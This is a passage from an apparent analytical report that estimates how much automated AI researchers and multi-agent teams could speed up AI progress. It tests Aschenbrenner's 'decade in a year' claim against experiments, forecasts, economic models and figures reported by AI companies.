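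AI researchers disagree about how much abundant AI labour would speed up AI progress. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, they suggested that it could catch subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and choose projects that need little computing power, though some expected the effect to be small. As a group, they thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but they stressed how uncertain they were.

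### What happens when agents work in teams

Companies already let AI agents divide up work, so researchers can measure what extra agents add, at least in small teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so its members had to share it.

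On financial analysis, teams of agents under a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On Minecraft planning puzzles, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Across all six sets of tasks, the average difference between teams and a single agent was close to zero.

The structure of the tasks explains the contrast. A question about a merger splits into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at once. Crafting an item in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item, in that order. When a team split these steps among different agents, it used its budget on messages about a job that one agent finishes in three steps.

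Coordination also grew faster than team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the total number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. A single agent needed about 7 turns for a task, and the curve gives 157 in total for a team of ten. That is about 16 turns per agent, more than twice what one agent needs working alone (own arithmetic). In trials with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less beyond five agents in teams with a coordinator.

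This design is harsher than Aschenbrenner's scenario. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, which is less than an hour of human thought even at his rate. A company that adds automated researchers also adds the tokens they use. Three other experiments let teams use more tokens than a single agent.

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a manager agent assign work to two or four engineer agents. Each engineer worked on its own copy of the files and tested its changes before the manager merged them. The tasks were to reproduce research papers in code and to write Python libraries that pass a set of tests. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent with one that could start up to 20 helpers. They drew 60 tasks at random. Half the tasks were to build a library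 from a written specification, and half were to rebuild a program from a working original. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) describes tests in which small Claude models repaired artificial programs. Each part of a program had five bugs and a fixed interface with the rest.

The table compares one agent with a team. The figures from Geng and Neubig are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cost multiples are this report's own calculations, except those for the repair tasks, which cover only the text the agents read.

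| Task | Score, one agent → team | Minutes, one agent → team | Team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce research papers | 57 → 63 | 30 → 35 | 2.0 times |
| Write libraries that pass given tests | 53 → 59 | 12 → 26 | 4.3 times |
| Build libraries from a specification | 68 → 71 | 27 → 19 | 3.8 times |
| Rebuild programs | 76 → 77 | 39 → 40 | 3.2 times |
| Repair 4 separate parts | all solved | 2.4 → 3.5 | 2.2 times |
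| Repair 32 separate parts | all solved | 15.3 → 4.1 | 2.0 times |

Only the last row shows a large time saving, and there someone had divided the work before the agents started. That team's speed advantage drops from 3.7 times to 2.4 times if checking each result takes a minute. In the second row, a manager with four engineers took more than twice as long as a single agent. Their higher score may be partly due to their larger allowance of steps, though Geng and Neubig found that a single agent gained little from twice as many steps.

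The third row gives a crude estimate of λ. A team that spent 3.8 times as much on tokens finished 1.4 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.24, not counting its slightly better score. For rebuilding programs, the exponent is zero (own arithmetic). These values are for ordinary coding jobs of under an hour, and a team could do better on work that takes months.

Lyu and colleagues found some support for that. They let both setups continue on three hard tasks until a large budget ran out, with up to 20 hours for the single agent. At equal cost, the team eventually overtook the single agent on two tasks, though only one lead was clear, and fell behind on the third. The teams wrote their code in more and smaller pieces, which may make it easier to keep improving.

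Some of the teams' advantage had little to do with the number of agents. A single agent often stopped as soon as its own few checks passed. On 16 hard tasks, a one-sentence instruction to begin by studying the original program raised a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent's score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Adding helpers raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Helpers also benefited from starting with an empty conversation. When Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent a fresh start on its own code, it made faster early progress than one that continued its old session. This seems at odds with Aschenbrenner's hope that copies will gain from sharing as much context as possible.

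Better models may gain less from working in a team, but the evidence is mixed. On those 16 tasks, the average gain from a team fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. But among the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points to 8.4 over the same generations. Two runs of the same setup differed by about 7 points on average, so the trend could go either way.

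### From more code to finished work

Larger groups of agents have completed large projects. Lyu and colleagues cite a report that 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a working Linux kernel. In July 2026, about 50 agent workflows ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Both projects suit large groups because each agent can check its own part without consulting the others, by testing the compiler on existing programs or comparing the port with the original.

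AI research has fewer such guides, but companies are trying out large numbers of agents. Lermen cites a 2026 report that Anthropic ran thousands of agents in parallel on the open AI alignment problem of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. That many agents can evidently work on one problem, but the number alone doesn't show how much the last thousand added.

Outside the laboratories, much of the extra effort does not seem to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding activity measured labour and releases measured output, λ would be about 0.25 (own arithmetic). This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of their range and releases differ in size.

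People still have to direct the agents and check what they produce. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once and found that coordinating and monitoring the agents was already a burden. The paper introduced a tool to reduce that burden and concluded that making parallel work easier to coordinate and monitor does not by itself make it easier to verify. Fully automated researchers would take over verification from people, but they would then have to judge each other's work.

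AI research contains both kinds of work. A company can try a hundred training settings at once or have a thousand copies each read a different set of papers, and for such work λ may be close to 1 if there are enough chips. The company must then decide which results to believe and what to try next, and each decision depends on the one before. More copies of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have followed up the approaches the agents dropped, but one copy would still have had to recognise the best result, and the agents lacked judgment.

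The mixture probably differs between parts of the field. Work on making a small model train faster has a clear score, so thousands of copies can compete and the company can keep the best result, but there is no such score for finding out why a model behaves as it does. An AI company could measure the exponent for its own research by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies the same goal and the same chips and comparing what they find.

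## From more research effort to ten years of progress in one

Aschenbrenner's 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress in a year is ten times the usual pace of about half an OOM a year. The number of automated researchers affects only the tenfold speed-up, but the usual pace is uncertain too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates that differ from Aschenbrenner's 3.2-fold a year. One puts progress in pretraining, the initial training on text, at threefold a year. Two cover all the stages of training and give 3.5-fold and tenfold. Another puts progress in methods for pretraining small models at only 1.5-fold a year. Ten years at these rates would yield 4.8, 5.4, 10 and 1.8 OOMs (own arithmetic), so a decade of progress equals 5 OOMs only if Aschenbrenner's trend is right.

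### The exponent behind a tenfold speed-up

The exponent that turns a millionfold increase in research effort into a tenfold speed-up is one sixth, or about 0.17, because 10 is the sixth root of 1,000,000. It is lower than most guesses for λ because it also covers the time researchers spend waiting for chips. The chapter's other figures give slightly different exponents, 0.2 for a 100,000-fold increase and 0.13 for 100 million researchers each working at 100 times human speed (own arithmetic).

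Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the main bottleneck. He gets his factor of ten by assuming that automated researchers would use it at least ten times better than people do, because they would avoid bugs, run only informative experiments and test more ideas on small models. By his estimate, a company could by then train 100,000 GPT-4-level models in a year. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that getting experiments right the first time should reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also notes that some researchers already make ten times as much progress as others with the same chips.

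Company spending gives a rough check on the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, if a company divides its budget well, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company adds 1% of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a leading model, so 1% more researchers would add about 0.33% to total research effort. If doubling total effort gives only 1.4 times the progress (an exponent of 0.5), the exponent for researchers alone is 0.17, the same as Aschenbrenner's (own arithmetic). The match is partly luck, since 0.5 is a guess. The estimate also holds only for small changes, and the exponent probably falls as each researcher gets fewer chips.

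The table shows how much faster progress becomes for three increases in research effort (own arithmetic). Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents would be a 20-fold increase for a company with 1,000 researchers. A company with 300 researchers would need 3 million human-equivalents for a 10,000-fold increase, a number within the range calculated for Aschenbrenner's fleet from measured token use.

| Increase in research effort | Exponent 0.17 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 |
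|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 times | 4.8 | 16 | 100 |
| 1 million times | 10 | 63 | 1,000 |

### When the exact headcount matters

If the headcount is 100 times too high, the speed-up at an exponent of one sixth falls from 10 to 4.6, so ten years of progress take a little over two years instead of one. At an exponent of 0.5, it falls from 1,000 to 100, which is still far more than Aschenbrenner needs. So he is right that the exact numbers matter little to whether research would become several times faster.

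They matter more to the tenfold claim. For a tenfold speed-up, a company with 300 researchers needs 30,000 human-equivalents at an exponent of 0.5, about 650,000 at 0.3, and 300 million at one sixth. His cautious exponent therefore leaves no room for error in the headcount. Based on measured token use, his fleet amounts to 0.5 to 5 million human-equivalents, which would speed up progress by a factor of 9 to 18 at 0.3 but only 3.4 to 5 at one sixth (own arithmetic).

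The initial number of AI researchers also matters. With 20 times the research effort, the speed-up is below five at every exponent in the table. If the first expert-level AIs are as expensive as Greenblatt suggested, the company has to reduce their cost before it can get ten years of progress in one.

The number of human researchers in the comparison is also uncertain. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's view that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. If 50 people matter instead of 300, every ratio is six times larger, but with an exponent of one sixth that adds only 35% to the speed-up (own arithmetic). Each copy would also have to meet a higher standard, that of those 50 people.

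All of this assumes that the same exponent applies from a few hundred researchers to hundreds of millions. If no amount of thought could make the chips more than five times as productive, the speed-up would stop at five, however many researchers there were.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers solve the easy problems first, so each gain takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Aschenbrenner accepts that this holds for AI and answers two objections that follow from it.

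The first objection is that 100 million automated researchers might be just enough to keep progress at its present pace. Aschenbrenner replies that this is far more than would be needed, since he estimates that a leading company might need only thousands of researchers in four years to sustain the pace. It would be a "knife-edge" coincidence if automation supplied exactly the right number. His reply holds even if the estimate of 100 million is much too high, because 500,000 human-equivalents would still be about a hundred times as many as 5,000 researchers (own arithmetic).

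The second objection is that progress would speed up but soon slow down again. Aschenbrenner first argues that the speedup could sustain itself. Better algorithms let automated researchers run on less compute, so the company can run more of them, and they find still better algorithms. He then argues that even if this process did not sustain itself, the initial jump in research effort is large enough to bring many OOMs of progress. He compares this to a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. Its growth would eventually return to the old rate, but only after decades of faster growth.

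Automated research speeds itself up if each tenfold gain in algorithms takes less than ten times the effort of the last. Aschenbrenner estimates the effort needed from recent history. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years, and he thinks the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold in that time, from tens to hundreds of people. If algorithms that are 100 times better let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and it needs only ten times as many to keep up the pace, progress accelerates.

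### The chips that grew along with the staff

In that estimate, all the progress comes from people, although companies were also adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the world's AI computing capacity, which is nearly 120-fold over four years. They put growth in the total staff of leading AI companies at two to three times a year, or 16- to 81-fold over four years (this report's arithmetic). That is more than Aschenbrenner's tenfold, though total staff includes many people who do no research.

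Their measure of research effort averages the growth rates of staff and chips, weighted by how much a company spends on each. If salaries make up a third and chips two thirds, Aschenbrenner's tenfold growth in staff becomes a 50-fold growth in research effort. With Cunningham's staff figures, effort grew 60- to 100-fold (own arithmetic). Either way, it grew almost as fast as the algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the exact shares, so they assume effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew threefold a year. They call the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of effort the return to research. It is 1 in their estimate and 2 in Aschenbrenner's.

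With a return of 1, progress keeps its speed only if 100-fold better algorithms provide 100 times as much of everything research needs, including computing power for experiments. Aschenbrenner argues that they do, because each tenfold gain in training efficiency also lets researchers run experiments with a tenth of the computing power. This holds if tests on models of a fixed size stay informative. If researchers must test ideas near the scale of the newest models, each test uses as large a share of the chips as before.

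Aschenbrenner's staff estimate could also be too high. He says it is unclear whether research effort grew even tenfold after adjusting for researchers' quality, and slower growth would mean a higher return on that effort.

### How long the boost would last

Neither answer to the second objection gives the time 5 OOMs would take, but the numbers above allow a rough calculation. Suppose the speed-up is always the sixth root of the ratio between the number of researchers the company has and the number it would need to keep up the old pace. The ratio starts at a million, so progress starts at ten times the old pace. The number needed then rises as ideas get harder to find. The table gives the time to 5 OOMs (own arithmetic).

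| Researchers needed after each 100-fold gain | If the number of automated researchers stays the same | If it grows in step with the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many (Aschenbrenner's estimate) | 20 months | 8 months |
| 100 times as many (a return of 1) | 36 months | 12 months |

Ten years of progress in one year therefore requires the feedback. Without it, the jump in headcount produces 3.5 OOMs in the first year by Aschenbrenner's estimate, or about seven years of ordinary progress, and 2.8 OOMs with a return of 1, or about five and a half years. Both results support his claim of a surge of many OOMs, but both are smaller than his headline figure.

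The true figure is probably between the two columns, because only some of the gains in training carry over to running the model. The first column may also be too optimistic. If harder ideas require more chips as well as more researchers, the boost fades sooner, because automation adds researchers but not chips.

### Ten years of methods with one year of chips

Training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, which is between one million and ten million times in a decade (own arithmetic). Past algorithmic progress happened while computation was growing at that rate. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a company would make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress while its training computation grew only as much as in a normal year.

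Cunningham and colleagues take this problem seriously because there is evidence that many methods help only in large training runs. Pretraining methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of their model, better methods stop helping once they need more computation than is available, and more automated research adds nothing until more chips arrive. In that case, a company could discover methods in 2028 that are useful only on the chips of 2035.

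Aschenbrenner expects some gains to avoid this limit. He says that improvements he calls "unhobbling", such as better training in how to reason, remove an obvious limitation of a model and often need little computation. He also thinks automated researchers might find a way to train models on the chips that normally serve customers, a one-time gain that he estimates would provide at least ten times more computing power.

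There is also a limit to how much algorithms can improve. Aschenbrenner points out that 25 more OOMs are impossible, because training a GPT-4-level model would then take fewer than ten calculations. He thinks 5 are plausible, since current methods are crude. For example, Meta's Llama 3 uses as much computation to predict the word "and" as to answer a complicated question, and models need far more data to learn than people do.

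Even if 5 OOMs exist, AI may be able to find only some of them. If training a model involves two steps and AI improves only one, the total computation can never fall below what the other step uses. A 100,000-fold gain therefore requires improvements to every step that uses more than a hundred-thousandth of the computation (own arithmetic). Some steps have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others and that progress will come in "growth spurts", which stall when the remaining steps become the bottleneck.

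### What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2024, a few months before Situational Awareness appeared, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in labour, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. They estimated how much sooner the company would then make three, ten and thirty years of progress.

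Their answer that a 900-fold increase would make progress 2 to 20 times faster implies an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44. With Aschenbrenner's exponent of one sixth, the same increase would make progress only about three times faster, so his assumption is near the cautious end of their range (own arithmetic). The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and warn that the group best represents researchers who already expected fast progress.

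Most of the five saw the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said their own company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They thought abundant labour would help small experiments most, because most of the time those take is spent writing code. But one warned that small experiments can mislead. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a researcher who tested the idea only on the small models might discard it.

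Other forecasters are more doubtful. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. Even Aschenbrenner's slower schedule has algorithmic progress at least tripling in 2027 or 2028. Forecasts from inside the industry are closer to his. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

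Anthropic has also described a middle course, in which AI does most of the work but people keep control of its direction. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path and thinks a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By this report's arithmetic, that 100- to 1,000-fold increase in labour would make progress about two to eight times faster, if progress scales with labour raised to a power between 0.17 and 0.3.

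### Is AI already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies added no staff or chips. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, on which a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort at least 2.7-fold to sustain the acceleration, or about 15% per point.

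The best available data suggest about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. In early 2025, nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. To meet the threshold, the 16-point gain would have had to make research effort about 12 times larger (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort.

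The result depends heavily on the return to research. If the return were 2, as in Aschenbrenner's estimate, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and the 9% would already exceed it (own arithmetic). Much of the disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion could sustain itself is therefore about how much of past progress came from chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 9% to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This acceleration might be limited to skills that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. In that case, algorithms could improve rapidly while AI's usefulness in other work barely changed.

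### What the companies report

OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind the figures it published in September 2026, but says many of its staff feel that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Its best-known figure is 3.1 workdays of agent time for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and is little guide to how many researchers they could replace. Even if an agent's workday contributed as much as a person's, total effort would be 4.1 times what people supply on their own, and progress would be 1.3 times as fast at an exponent of 0.17, 1.5 times at 0.3, and twice as fast at 0.5 (own arithmetic).

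Anthropic's figures show a faster change in who does the work. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint, and it either leads or works closely with people in more than 90% of the work. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (own arithmetic). The index, which Anthropic compiled from internal records such as Slack messages, measures the division of labour, not the pace of research.

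The reported gains shrink as the measure gets closer to finished research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubts that people can judge such gains accurately. It also criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research while people still do part of the work, which is what happens in Aschenbrenner's slower schedule.

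There are other signs of acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced the more capable Mythos two months later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks this could be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it is too early to tell. Shorter gaps between releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

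AI models' research judgment may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude models from 2025 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in half of the cases. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so in 64%. This matters for the exponent because researchers who choose better experiments get more out of the same chips.

OpenAI's figures also give some evidence of how scarce chips are. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot. On August 7, it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power that its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, making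 up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that OpenAI's research is limited more by chips than by ideas. OpenAI expects that computing power may hold back progress even more as automation removes other bottlenecks.
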